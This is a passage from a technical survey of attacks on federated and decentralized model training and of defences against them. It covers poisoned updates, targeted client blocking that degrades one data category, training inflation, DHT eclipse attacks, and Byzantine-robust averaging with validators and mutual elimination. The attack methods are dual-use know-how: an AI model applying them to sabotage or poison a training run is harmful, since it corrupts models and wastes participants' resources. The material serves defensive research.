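Malicious clients may lie about their shares or withhold them, so the server uses an error-correcting code. With N shares and a threshold of t, it can recover the right answer from q false shares and e missing ones as long as

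2q + e < N − t + 1

In a round of 100 clients, 99 check each update. If the designers plan for ten malicious clients, t is 11 and the right-hand side is 89. A false share counts as two missing ones, so even if ten clients send false shares, recovery still works with up to 68 other shares missing.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that, with 100 clients of whom 10% sent poisoned updates, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round to train a model to recognise handwritten digits, and that the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. Digit recognition takes only a small model, though, and the number of checks the group makes each round rises from 9,900 with 100 clients to 999,000 with 1,000.

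Each share is as long as the update, so a client in a group of 100 uploads about 99 times as much data as it would without protection. A 4-megabyte update becomes nearly 400 megabytes, which takes 53 seconds to upload at 60 megabits per second. In the 2017 protocol, which has no proofs, masking less than doubled the data when 1,024 clients each sent about a million numbers. Selecting fewer clients reduces the checking in EIFFeL but makes each selected attacker a larger part of the group.

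The value of a proof also depends on the test it shows an update has passed. EIFFeL assumes that honest updates always pass, but a strict test would exclude honest clients with unusual data, while a loose one would admit harmful updates. ACORN, another single-server system, also uses proofs to enforce limits on hidden updates. In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) object that EIFFeL and ACORN do not compare an update with the others in the same round.

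Their own system uses several servers to make that comparison. Clients encrypt their updates in a form that allows calculation without decryption. Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the system first multiplies the updates by a secret random number. The servers then calculate scores, such as the distances Krum uses, decrypt them and sort them as ordinary numbers. The multiplication hides the true scores but preserves their order, so the servers can tell which updates to reject.

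Kasyap and colleagues report that their system runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to ten times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that divide trust between servers. They also say that updates stay private unless all the servers collude. But if decrypting the results requires every server, any one of them can stop the round by refusing to take part.

In *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025), two servers score groups of clients by how far their updates deviate, and clients in suspicious groups lose credit. The method uses neither proofs nor encryption. It was tested with up to 30% malicious clients, and its reported overhead is 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round. This low overhead depends on both servers following the protocol, so the design does not protect against a server that stops cooperating.

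### Dropping the clients that matter most

Proofs that remove bad updates cannot restore good ones that never arrive. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022), Severi, Jagielski and colleagues studied an attacker who controls part of the network, for example through a compromised router, and blocks updates from chosen clients. The attacker wants the model to fail on one category of data while working normally on the rest. A government might do this to a word-prediction model to suppress a minority language.

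Encryption hides the contents of the updates but not which clients take part in a round. The attacker also joins as an ordinary client and receives each new version of the model. After every round it measures how much the model's error on the target category has fallen, and credits that improvement to all the clients that took part. Clients with useful data tend to be present when the error falls, so their average credit rises over many rounds. After 30 rounds the attacker starts blocking the clients with the highest averages, and the server continues with the updates it receives.

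In two of the experiments, the server selected ten of 60 clients per round, and only 15 of the 60 had data from the target category. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and DBPedia contains short texts. The table gives accuracy on the target category after 200 rounds with encrypted traffic.

| Clients blocked | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, chosen | DBPedia, random | DBPedia, chosen |
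|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 53% | 38% | 54% | 6% |
| 10 | 53% | 13% | 47% | 0% |
| 15 | 50% | 1% | 45% | 0% |

Blocking five chosen clients did more damage than blocking 15 at random. Five clients chosen at random include, on average, only one or two of the 15 that hold data from the target category, and blocking them removes other data in about the same proportion. A well-informed attacker blocks five of those 15, which raises the chance that a round includes no data from the target category from 4% to 14%. Blocking ten raises it to 39%. Severi and colleagues suggest that on complex data the model forgets a category in rounds that include no examples of it.

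The attack depends on finding the right clients. After observing 30 rounds of encrypted traffic, the attacker had correctly identified ten of the 15 clients on DBPedia, but fewer than five on a set of handwritten digits. On the digits, blocking 15 chosen clients lowered accuracy on the target digit only from 80% to 71%.

In a longer DBPedia experiment with a different target category, blocking five clients reduced accuracy on that category from 87% to 22% with encrypted traffic and to 17% without encryption. Across the experiments with encrypted traffic, overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so a server that monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

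In the proposed defence, the server uses the attacker's method to identify which clients improve the model on the category it wants to protect, then doubles their chance of selection. If it correctly identifies all 15, they fill half the places in each round instead of a quarter. Even with five of them blocked, about 3.3 useful updates arrive per round, compared with 2.5 before the attack. In the longer DBPedia experiment, the defence raised accuracy to 97% with encrypted traffic, above the original 87%.

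The defence works only if the server knows which category to protect and has test data for it. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server as well, so the server has no better information than the attacker. In a digit experiment where nine of 100 clients had the target data, the attack reduced accuracy from 66% to 52%. The defence raised it to 76% when the server could see individual updates, but only to 67% under secure aggregation. On DBPedia the difference was one percentage point. If the attacker blocks every client with the relevant data, extra selection achieves nothing, and the server has to find new clients with similar data.

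A dishonest server can do the same harm without controlling the network. Kasyap and colleagues want clients to be able to detect when a server selectively drops honest clients' updates, among other threats. Secure aggregation alone does not prevent this, because the server can claim that a client has left. With a threshold of 67, the server could exclude 33 clients of its choice from every round of 100 and still obtain a valid sum.

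### Making training last longer

An attacker can also waste participants' resources by keeping a run from stopping. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh described this attack in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020) and called it training inflation. The attacker controls many fake clients and uses them to manipulate the signal the server relies on to decide that training is complete.

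Suppose a server stops training when the model's measured error has not improved for ten rounds. If fake clients can hold back the model's progress and then allow a small improvement every ninth round, the count never reaches ten. Every round finishes on time, so no timeout detects the problem, but honest clients continue to spend battery power and data on a model that hardly improves. A fixed limit on rounds reduces the waste, but it also stops an honest run that needs more time, so the server has to estimate the length of training in advance.

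### What researchers call denial of service

The September 2026 survey by Raj and colleagues describes denial-of-service attacks as attacks that substantially disrupt convergence and affect the accuracy of the model's output. Its examples include flooding the server or network so that clients cannot connect, and it lists training inflation in the same table. Both fit the usual meaning of denial of service, which is halting or slowing a system.

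The survey also reports a broader use of "denial of service." One paper it cites applies the term to any untargeted attack by fake clients, including one that only makes the finished model less accurate. Another, from 2023, has "denial-of-service" in its title but is about model poisoning. The survey's table still lists it as an attack on servers and network traffic. The survey puts attacks that delay messages or reduce bandwidth, which can slow a run directly, under a separate heading for communication channels.

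The difference affects how researchers test defences. Severi and colleagues measure accuracy after a fixed number of rounds, which suits an attack that damages the model while training continues. That measurement would not show whether a defence had made each round take 30 times as long, or how many rounds the server had to abort before completing the last one.

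## Averaging without a server, 2020–2022

A federated run depends on its server, so anyone who disables the server stops the run. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at the Russian technology company Yandex and several universities developed ways to train a model without a server, on volunteers' computers. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) introduced the first of these, a system called Learning@home. The system divides each layer of a model into many small networks, called experts, and spreads them over the volunteers' computers. In each layer, an input goes to only a few experts, and the system averages their outputs. If one expert doesn't respond in time, the system averages the rest.

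Ryabinin and Gusev simulated accidental failures in a test on a small language model by making 10% of requests to experts fail. Training continued, and the failures improved the result, which they attribute to the random gaps keeping the model from memorizing a small dataset. They list deliberate denial-of-service, Sybil and eclipse attacks as known risks of peer-to-peer networks, and warn that a single expert returning invalid numbers could spoil the output of the whole network. Hardened versions of the directory that such networks rely on already existed, but Ryabinin and Gusev built their prototype on a standard version and left improvements to future work.

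### The shared directory and how a peer can lose access to it

Peers without a server need another way to find each other. Learning@home uses a distributed hash table (DHT), a directory spread over all the participants. Each entry has a key, such as the name of an expert, and a value, such as the address of the computer that holds that expert. A hash function turns the key into a number that looks random. Each peer has a random number as its ID, and the k peers whose IDs are closest to the key's number store copies of the entry.

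In Kademlia, the most popular kind of DHT, the distance between two numbers is their XOR. To calculate it, a peer writes both numbers in binary, puts a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they agree, and reads the result as a number. Suppose a key's number is 1011 and k is 2:

| Peer's ID | XOR with 1011 | Distance | Stores the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0001 | 1 | Yes |
| 1001 | 0010 | 2 | Yes |
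| 1111 | 0100 | 4 | No |
| 0011 | 1000 | 8 | No |

Each peer knows only a few others, roughly ten in a network of 1,000. To look up a key, it asks the contact closest to the key, which replies with the addresses of even closer peers. Each reply roughly halves the remaining distance, so about ten requests are enough. In a test by Ryabinin and Gusev, finding the best four experts took 0.32 seconds with 100 DHT nodes and 0.76 seconds with 10,000.

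An attacker can flood the DHT with requests or junk entries. If all peers look up the same key before they average, an attacker who overloads only the k peers that store it can keep everyone from finding each other. Extra copies help against accidental failures, because one reachable copy is enough, but the attacker can look up where the copies are as easily as anyone else.

In an eclipse attack, the attacker fills the victim's contact list with false peers. All the victim's requests then go to the attacker, who can ignore them or reply with the addresses of more false peers. The victim is still connected to the internet but can neither find honest peers nor announce itself to them.

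The attacker can also target a single entry by holding all five of its copies. An attacker with 30% of the IDs has only a 0.24% chance of doing this for a given entry if IDs are random. If participants can choose their own IDs, the attacker needs only five identities placed next to the entry's key.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) protects DHT entries against forgery by requiring peers to sign the entries they write. The signature also covers an expiry time, and peers prefer the entry that expires last, so an attacker cannot record an old entry and use it to replace a newer one. Signatures do not prevent attackers from withholding entries, however, so a peer surrounded by attackers remains cut off.

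### Butterfly all-reduce

Once peers have found each other, they can average their gradients with butterfly all-reduce. Each of n peers cuts its gradient into n slices and sends one slice to each of the others. The first peer averages everyone's first slice, the second peer everyone's second slice, and so on. Each peer then sends its finished slice to all the others. With three peers and gradients of three numbers:

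| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gradient | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B's gradient | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C's gradient | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Peer that computes it | A | B | C |

Each peer uploads slightly less than two full gradients in total, no matter how many peers take part. A central server with 16 workers would receive 16 gradients and send out 16 results.

If C stops responding after receiving its slices, A and B lack a third of the result. With n peers, one that stops responding withholds 1/n of the result, which is about 1.1 million weights for 16 peers and a model with 18 million weights. To replace the missing slice, the other peers would have to agree that C has failed, choose a substitute and send it their numbers again.

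The usual response to a peer failing is to restart the averaging, which becomes impractical in large groups. If each of 1,024 peers fails 0.5% of the time, only about one attempt in 170 succeeds. In *Moshpit SGD*, Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of 512 to 1,024 peers and found that this failure rate led to a prohibitive number of retries.

### How Moshpit SGD confines a failure

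Moshpit SGD has peers average in small groups and change groups after every round. Suppose nine peers hold the numbers 1 to 9 and form a three-by-three grid. They first average within each row and then within each column:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Row 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Row 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 8, 8 | 5, 5, 5 |

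After two rounds, all nine peers have the exact average, although each has exchanged data with only four others. If one peer in the first row fails during round 1, its row skips the round and keeps the values 1, 2 and 3. The other rows finish normally. If the failed peer returns for round 2, the three columns average 4.67, 5 and 5.33, and another round within the rows brings all nine peers to 5.

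The peers arrange this without a coordinator. Within a group, each peer averages a different slice, and the slice's number determines which group it joins next, so two peers that have just worked together go to different groups. Peers with the same group number find each other through the DHT.

In a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 peers, a group of 32 completes its round about 85% of the time if each peer fails 0.5% of the time. Ryabinin and colleagues also analysed a simpler version, in which N peers form r random groups each round and none fail. They proved that each round multiplies the peers' expected mean squared distance from the true average by

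(r − 1)/N + r/N²

For 1,024 peers in 32 groups, this is about 0.03, so each round removes 97% of the remaining error.

Peers may also fail while a group is forming. Each peer asks to join the group of whichever peer started looking first. That peer becomes the leader and gives all members the same list of participants. If the leader fails, the others form a group around another peer. Forming a group takes less than a second for 64 peers in one cloud region and up to nine seconds for ordinary computers around the world. Peers start looking for a group 15 seconds before they expect to average, and in at least 95% of rounds the group is ready in time.

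Ryabinin and colleagues used the system to train ALBERT-large, a language model with 18 million weights, on cheap rented graphics processors that their owners could withdraw at any time. Between 30 and 66 were active at once, and training was 1.5 times as fast as on a single server with eight high-end processors.

Moshpit SGD handles unreliable peers but doesn't defend against malicious ones. Peers choose leaders by the start time each reports from its own clock, so an attacker could claim an early start, get peers to join its group and then stop responding. The groups also depend on the DHT, and Pluralis later had failures in both its DHT and its all-reduce during a live run.

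A peer that sends a false value affects many more peers than one that sends nothing. If the peer holding 3 in the example reports 300 instead, its row averages to 101. Averaging the columns in the next round spreads the error to all nine peers, which end up with 38 instead of 5.

### Commitments, clipping and random checks

Gorbunov and colleagues, who presented their work at a conference in 2022, designed a form of butterfly all-reduce for groups in which some peers are malicious. They assume that everyone has the same training data and that fewer than half the peers are Byzantine. A training step works as follows:

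1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of data chosen by a public random seed, so anyone can repeat the computation later.
2. It cuts the gradient into slices and broadcasts a hash of each one. The hash acts as a short fingerprint, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible.
3. It sends the slices to the other peers, who check them against the hashes.
4. Each peer combines the slices it has received, broadcasts a hash of the result and then sends the result to everyone.
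5. The peers draw a shared random number, which they use to test the combined slices and to select validators.
6. Each validator repeats another peer's gradient computation instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.

Because peers send the hashes first, a cheating peer cannot substitute an honest gradient after learning that a validator will check its work. To draw the random number, each peer picks a secret string of bits and broadcasts its hash. The peers reveal their strings only after all these hashes have arrived, then combine the strings to get the random number. A peer that dislikes the outcome could refuse to reveal its string, but the others would notice, ban it and draw again.

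In step 4, the peers use a rule called CenteredClip instead of a plain average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had proposed it in 2020 for training with a trusted server. The rule starts from a guess v and repeatedly improves it:

v_new = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / |xᵢ − v|)

Each value xᵢ pulls the guess towards itself by the distance between them, up to a maximum of τ. Take the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 50 from the earlier Krum example, with τ = 0.5. Starting from 0.6, the five pulls are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.5. Their average is 0.1, so the guess moves to 0.7. It then moves to 0.72 and eventually settles at 0.725, compared with an honest average of 0.6. The result would be the same if the junk value were five million instead of 50.

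A very large τ gives the plain average, while a small one gives a result close to a median. With τ = 0.1, the result here is 0.6. Krum selects a single vector, but with CenteredClip every honest peer influences the result.

A malicious peer could also announce a false result for the slice it combines. The other peers can detect this because the pulls add up to zero when the result is correct. The correct result, 0.725, gives pulls of −0.325, −0.225, −0.125, 0.175 and 0.5. If the peer announced 0.9 instead, the pulls would add up to −0.7.

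Real slices contain many numbers, so sending every pull to everyone would use too much bandwidth. Instead, each peer measures its pull along a randomly chosen direction to get a single number, and everyone checks that these numbers add up to zero. Accomplices can misreport their numbers to hide a false result, but a validator who repeats their computations will find the discrepancy.

### Accusations

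A validator that finds a discrepancy broadcasts an accusation. All other peers then repeat the accused peer's computation and compare the results with what it broadcast earlier. If they find an error, they ban the accused and anyone who covered for it; otherwise, they ban the accuser.

An attacker can slow training only so much with false accusations. Each one makes everyone repeat a gradient computation, but the attacker loses an identity each time, so seven attackers can force at most seven repeats.

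Validators can also be malicious and approve false gradients from their accomplices. With 16 peers, seven of them attackers, and one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator checks an attacker is 9/16 × 7/15, or about 26%, at each step. If the attackers send false gradients at every step, catching all seven takes about 37 steps on average. An attacker can stay in the run longer by cheating less often, but then does less damage per step.

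### Withheld messages and mutual elimination

Peers can resolve an accusation only when everyone can check the evidence. If a peer fails to broadcast a hash, or does not validate when selected, everyone can see this, and the others ban it immediately. But if peer A says it never received a slice from peer B, no one else can tell whether B withheld it or A is lying. The same problem arises if B sends A data that does not match the hash, because only A has seen the data.

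For these cases, Gorbunov and colleagues introduced a rule that can be called mutual elimination: any peer may remove another without proof, but the peer that does so must leave the run too. When A removes B, the run loses one honest peer and one attacker if B withheld the slice from an honest A, or if A lied about an honest B. If both are attackers, the run loses two attackers.

An attacker might try to remove many honest peers at once by sending nothing to any of them. To prevent this, the peers collect all removal requests until the end of the step and process them in a fixed order. Once a request has removed a peer, they ignore any later request involving that peer. If nine honest peers complain about the same attacker, only the first complaint counts, and the other eight peers stay.

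With 16 peers, of whom seven are attackers, each attacker can take one honest peer with it:

| Eliminations | Honest peers left | Attackers left | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 44% |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst case, only two honest peers remain. Gorbunov and colleagues accept this because their proofs depend on an honest majority, and each elimination makes that majority larger. If the rule removed only the peer named in the complaint, an attacker could stay in the run and expel honest peers one by one. If it removed no one, an attacker could withhold a slice at every step.

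The proofs, however, count how many steps the model needs, while a denial-of-service attacker cares about how long those steps take. The attackers have lost their places, but they have also removed seven of the nine honest machines. If the two remaining peers keep the original total batch size, each has to process eight times as much data per step as when all 16 shared the work.

The rule also applies to accidental delays. Suppose a faulty connection between two honest peers delays a slice past the time limit. The recipient removes both of them, which leaves seven honest peers and seven attackers. The proofs no longer apply, because they require attackers to make up less than half of the group. The analysis in effect treats an honest peer with a bad connection as Byzantine, so a run on home computers needs extra honest peers to offset those removed for bad connections.

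### A computation test for newcomers

Under these rules, the list of peers can only shrink. Gorbunov and colleagues add a trial period to let new peers join without letting one attacker join under many names.

A newcomer computes gradients like other peers and publishes their hashes in a signed record, which the DHT can store. The other peers leave these gradients out of the average, and the newcomer cannot combine slices or act as a validator. Randomly chosen validators check some of its gradients, and the newcomer becomes a full member once they have approved T gradients. A single missing or false hash leads to a ban, during the trial or afterwards.

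With n peers and m validators per step, T checks by honest validators take an average of

T × n / (m × h) steps

where h is the honest share of the peers. If T is 10, and two validators per step check a group of 16 with nine honest members, the trial lasts about 142 steps.

An attacker with one graphics processor can run one identity honestly and pass. If it splits the processor's time equally between two identities, each can send a correct hash only half the time. Each identity then has a 1 in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) chance of passing ten checks, and both pass about once in a million attempts. The attacker therefore does best by running one identity, and the number of identities it can keep in the run depends on its computing power.

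Attackers can gain a small advantage by approving each other's work without checking it and using the time saved to run more identities. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore require that attackers hold somewhat less than half of the total computing power. They describe the test as a heuristic and do not prove that it works.

A banned attacker can also return under a new name by completing the trial again. The trial length T should therefore be long enough for the model to recover from one attack and make some progress before the attacker can start another. In the experiments, a trial lasting 10% of the total training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. When about 20% of the peers were attackers, a trial lasting 1% of the training time was enough. An attacker who only wants to shrink the group can use mutual elimination after each trial, which removes one honest peer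 for each trial's worth of computation.

To limit the time validators spend on newcomers, the run accepts at most half as many newcomers as it has full members, and the rest wait in a queue. A group of 16 therefore has eight trial places. An attacker can also occupy these places with identities that send random hashes, which takes almost no computation, and honest newcomers have to wait until a validator catches those identities.

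### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ALBERT

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on an image classifier and a language model. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories.

| | CIFAR-10 | ALBERT-large, 16 machines | ALBERT-large, 64 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 7 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 31 of 64 |
| Validators per step | 1 or 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First step attacked | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1,000 or 5,000 | 1,000 or 5,000 |

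On CIFAR-10, the attackers behaved honestly at first and then all sent false gradients at every step. In some tests they sent reversed gradients or large vectors in a shared random direction, both multiplied by 1,000. In others they used wrong labels, sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old or used more subtle distortions. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

With strong clipping (τ = 1) and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except "A little is enough", in which colluding attackers keep their values within the normal range of honest gradients. Guaranteeing recovery from that attack required two validators. Competing methods that relied on a trusted server, including the original CenteredClip, failed against most attacks.

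Without an attack, the protocol had little effect on learning. The unprotected model classified 93.5% of the test pictures correctly. With the protocol, final accuracy was 0.6% lower under strong clipping and 0.1% higher under weak clipping (τ = 10). When attackers cheated only once every ten steps, they stayed in the run longer but did less damage, and one validator was enough.

When no one attacked, ALBERT's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was at most 1.3% higher with the protocol than without it. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been trained to the same point from scratch.

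In the 64-machine test, the peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the model caught up with its original course after about 150 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues ran this test only once for each of two attacks. With 16 machines, a step took 28.6 seconds on average; at that speed, 150 steps would take about 71 minutes.

The protocol's overhead is modest for groups of this size. Two validators among 16 peers use an eighth of the computing power, and CenteredClip lengthened an ALBERT step by less than 4%, even during an attack. Besides the gradients, peers exchange short messages, and the volume per peer grows with the square of the number of peers. This is negligible for 64 peers but would become a burden with thousands.

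The attackers in these experiments all sent false gradients. None withheld slices, triggered mutual eliminations or tried to get fake newcomers through the trial. The results therefore show that the protocol can remove peers that send false gradients, but its defences against peers that withhold data have only theoretical support.

### Public data and an honest majority

Validators can repeat a computation only if they have its data, so the protocol suits models trained on public text or images but not federated learning on data from private phones or hospital records. Gorbunov and colleagues also cite a theorem on the limits of training with private data. If honest workers' data differ, no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate result, even with a trusted server, because an attacker can send a gradient that looks as if it came from unusual but genuine data.

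Comparing hashes also requires two computers to produce exactly the same gradient, because any difference changes the hash. Different graphics processors can round numbers differently, so an honest peer could fail a check. The ALBERT tests avoided this problem by using the same type of processor in all 16 machines, which would be harder to arrange among volunteers.

If attackers form a majority, they can bias the shared random number and pull the combined gradient in their direction. Even below half, the guarantees weaken as the number of attackers grows. The error bound that Gorbunov and colleagues quote for CenteredClip applies when at most 10% of workers are Byzantine, but attackers made up 19% to 48% of the peers in the paper's experiments. The method also relies on honest peers' broadcasts reaching all the others, however many false identities an attacker creates. It uses GossipSub for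 this, an existing protocol whose developers had tested it against such attacks.

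## Workers that vanish during internet training, 2023–2026

In Moshpit SGD and the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, every peer holds the whole model, so a home graphics card can't take part once the model has billions of weights. Pipeline parallelism removes that limit by splitting the model into stages, but a run then needs a worker for each stage. In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues proposed giving each stage several interchangeable workers and choosing a new route through them for every piece of work.

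### How SWARM routes work around missing workers

In SWARM, each worker holds the layers of one stage and does the computing for them. Separate programs called trainers, which need no GPU, split each batch into microbatches. A trainer looks up the workers for each stage in a distributed hash table (DHT), sends a microbatch through one worker per stage, and then sends the gradients back.

The trainer keeps a running total of each worker's processing time and gives the next microbatch to the worker with the lowest total. If worker A takes one second per microbatch and worker B takes two, then after six microbatches A has processed four and B two, and both totals are four seconds. Faster workers get more work, so a slow one doesn't hold up the others in its stage.

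If a worker fails or doesn't respond in time, the trainer bans it and sends the microbatch to another worker in the same stage, which has the same weights. The ban lasts until the worker announces itself in the DHT again, which happens every few minutes. If a worker leaves after computing some of the gradients for a step, other workers compute replacements, so the step still uses the planned number of examples. A worker that accepts work and never returns a result can therefore make a trainer wait for one timeout every few minutes, but it doesn't stop the run.

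Departures can also leave one stage with too few workers. To correct this, workers regularly compare the queues of waiting work in all stages, and one worker moves from the least loaded stage to the most loaded. It downloads the new stage's weights from a worker already there. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 32 hours of records from a real run. The simulation matched the recorded number and timing of departures but removed machines from randomly chosen stages. The table gives the work done as a share of what perfect balancing would have achieved.

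| Time between moves | Whole period | Last hour |
|---|---|---|
| No moves | 82.7% | 45.4% |
| 300 seconds | 95.8% | 88.9% |
| 60 seconds | 97.6% | 91.7% |

### Why one empty stage stops the whole model

A model with three stages computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input and each f is one stage. If any stage has no workers, the run cannot complete a microbatch, even if every other machine is working.

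The run slows down well before a stage is empty. Suppose four stages have ten equally fast workers each, and nine workers leave the second stage. The run still has 31 of its 40 workers, but the one worker left in that stage limits it to a tenth of its original speed. Rebalancing can fix this because workers moved from other stages can download the stage's weights from the remaining worker. If that worker leaves too, the current weights for a quarter of the model are lost.

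Ryabinin and colleagues state that SWARM needs at least one working peer in every stage and at least one trainer. They trained a three-stage model with about one billion weights for roughly four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. The model learned about as well as a comparison model trained conventionally. Each stage had more than 130 workers on average, so ordinary withdrawals were unlikely to leave any stage without workers.

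### INTELLECT-1: detecting silence within seconds

Many later runs avoid empty stages. Macrocosmos, which uses pipeline parallelism itself, notes in its post *Orion-100B* that every peer in INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience and Covenant-72B hosts the full model. Any surviving peer can then supply a complete copy, but each peer needs far more memory.

INTELLECT-1 was trained on machines from 30 providers, with up to 14 machines running at once, each with eight high-end processors. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system detected departures. Each machine sent a short signal, called a heartbeat, every two seconds. If none arrived for six seconds, the system removed the machine from the group. A machine that left on purpose, or had time to react before a crash, sent a final "deathrattle" message so that the others didn't have to wait. If a machine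 failed during an all-reduce, the others tried to complete it without that machine.

The machines completed 100 steps in the 38 minutes of computing between exchanges. The table compares this schedule with a hypothetical one in which the same machines synchronize after every step. The table excludes the time the exchanges take.

| | Every step | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost if one machine misses one exchange | 23 seconds | 38 minutes |
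| Exchanges per 38 minutes of computing | 100 | 1 |
| Slowdown from waiting six seconds at every exchange | 26% | 0.3% |

An honest machine that fails at 1% of exchanges loses 1% of its work on either schedule. An attacker that withholds its result wastes only its own 38 minutes of computing, while the other machines lose the time they spend waiting for that result.

A heartbeat shows only that a machine is connected. In INTELLECT-1, a separate process on each machine sent the heartbeats, so a machine could in principle keep sending them while withholding its part of the average. The run would then have to rely on the time limits for the exchange, which Jaghouar and colleagues set by trial and error. The median exchange took 103 seconds within the United States and 469 seconds worldwide, and some worldwide exchanges took up to twice as long. A limit long enough for the slowest honest exchange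 therefore also lets an attacker delay the run for several minutes.

Partial failures were harder to handle than complete ones. The processors in each machine exchanged different parts of the model in separate groups, and each group detected failures on its own. If a machine failed in only some of the groups, processes on the same computer could have different records of which machines were still in the run. Their timeouts then no longer matched, which could lead to further timing errors. Jaghouar and colleagues describe keeping timeouts consistent as an open challenge.

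The run survived individual departures, but when four of 12 machines disappeared at once, training became less stable and the team restarted from a saved copy of the model. The team also paused all active machines whenever a new machine downloaded the model, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Letting training continue during the download had worked, but it caused small jumps in the new machine's error. The pause was acceptable because a machine joined only every few days and the team approved participants. In an open run with the same rule, one new machine every two hours would stop training for a quarter to half of the time.

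### Psyche: agreeing on which updates arrived

Peers that continue without a missing update have to agree that it is missing. Suppose peer D's update reaches A and B just before a deadline but reaches C just after it. A and B average four updates and C averages three, so C's model no longer matches theirs, although no machine has failed. An attacker could cause the same split by sending its update to only some of the peers.

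In Psyche, a training network run by the company Nous Research, participants called witnesses record which updates arrived. If all peers apply exactly the updates in an agreed record, C can determine from the record that it needs D's update before it continues. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the network as secured by the consensus of the Solana blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Hermes 4.3 was the company's first production model whose post-training, the stage after initial training, took place entirely on Psyche.

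Witnesses can disappear like any other participant. A system that needs reports from only a majority of them can continue when some disappear, as long as attackers don't control enough witnesses to prevent a majority from reporting.

### Node-0: ordinary failures in an open run

Epoch AI singles out Pluralis as a decentralized training project that has experimented with splitting the model among peers instead of copying it to each one. In September 2025 Pluralis ran Node-0, in which volunteers trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin reports 303 active participants over more than three weeks, many with connections slower than 100 megabits per second. The model's error tracked that of a centrally trained comparison model.

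Node-0 took its routing from SWARM and much of its networking from Hivemind, an open-source library for training without a server. Snewin describes its faults in unusual detail. They were ordinary failures, not recorded attacks, but an attacker could cause several of them deliberately.

#### Partial averaging

Pluralis first tried Moshpit SGD to average gradients within each stage. It needed several rounds per average, which took too long, and it relied on groups of perhaps 50 to 100 workers. Stages often had far fewer, so groups frequently failed to form. Pluralis replaced Moshpit SGD with a butterfly all-reduce that keeps whatever it has already averaged when a worker disappears.

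Suppose the three peers in the earlier butterfly example are workers in one stage, and B fails before sending anything:

| | Slice 1 (A averages) | Slice 2 (B averages) | Slice 3 (C averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gradient | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B's gradient | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C's gradient | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| A's result | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| C's result | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Result if B had not failed | 3 | 3 | 6 |

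A and C average slices 1 and 3 without B's values. Nobody averages slice 2, so A and C each use their own values for it. The round finishes on time, but the two workers apply different updates to a third of the stage's weights.

Snewin reports that such failures were frequent. In some rounds, workers averaged with only 10% of their peers. Pluralis continued after each failure instead of retrying, because retries would have taken too much of the run.

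#### Weight drift

When copies of the same stage apply different updates, their weights diverge, which Pluralis calls weight drift. If the weight for slice 2 was 2.00 and the step size is 0.1, worker A moves it to 1.40 and worker C to 1.70. If the next round succeeds with an average gradient of 1, both workers subtract 0.1, which gives 1.30 and 1.60, so the gap is still 0.30. Averaging gradients keeps identical copies identical but doesn't remove a gap that already exists.

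A worker that joins an averaging round too late also causes drift, because it updates old weights using only its own gradient. To counter this, Node-0 averaged the workers' weights after every fifth step using SPARTA, a method that exchanges only some of the weights each time to save bandwidth. If two workers had values of 1.30 and 1.60 for the same weight, averaging would give both 1.45.

Failed exchanges also disrupted gradient compression. Workers compressed gradients 64-fold before sending them, stored what the compression left out, and added it to the next gradient. When an exchange failed, some workers still updated this stored remainder as if the exchange had succeeded, and the error carried over into later steps. Pluralis added a backup copy that changes only after both parts of an exchange succeed.

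An attacker who repeatedly disappears in the middle of an exchange could increase drift without delaying any step. Node-0 removed workers that failed two exchanges in a row, but a worker that failed every other exchange would never meet that condition.

#### Late joiners and the shared directory

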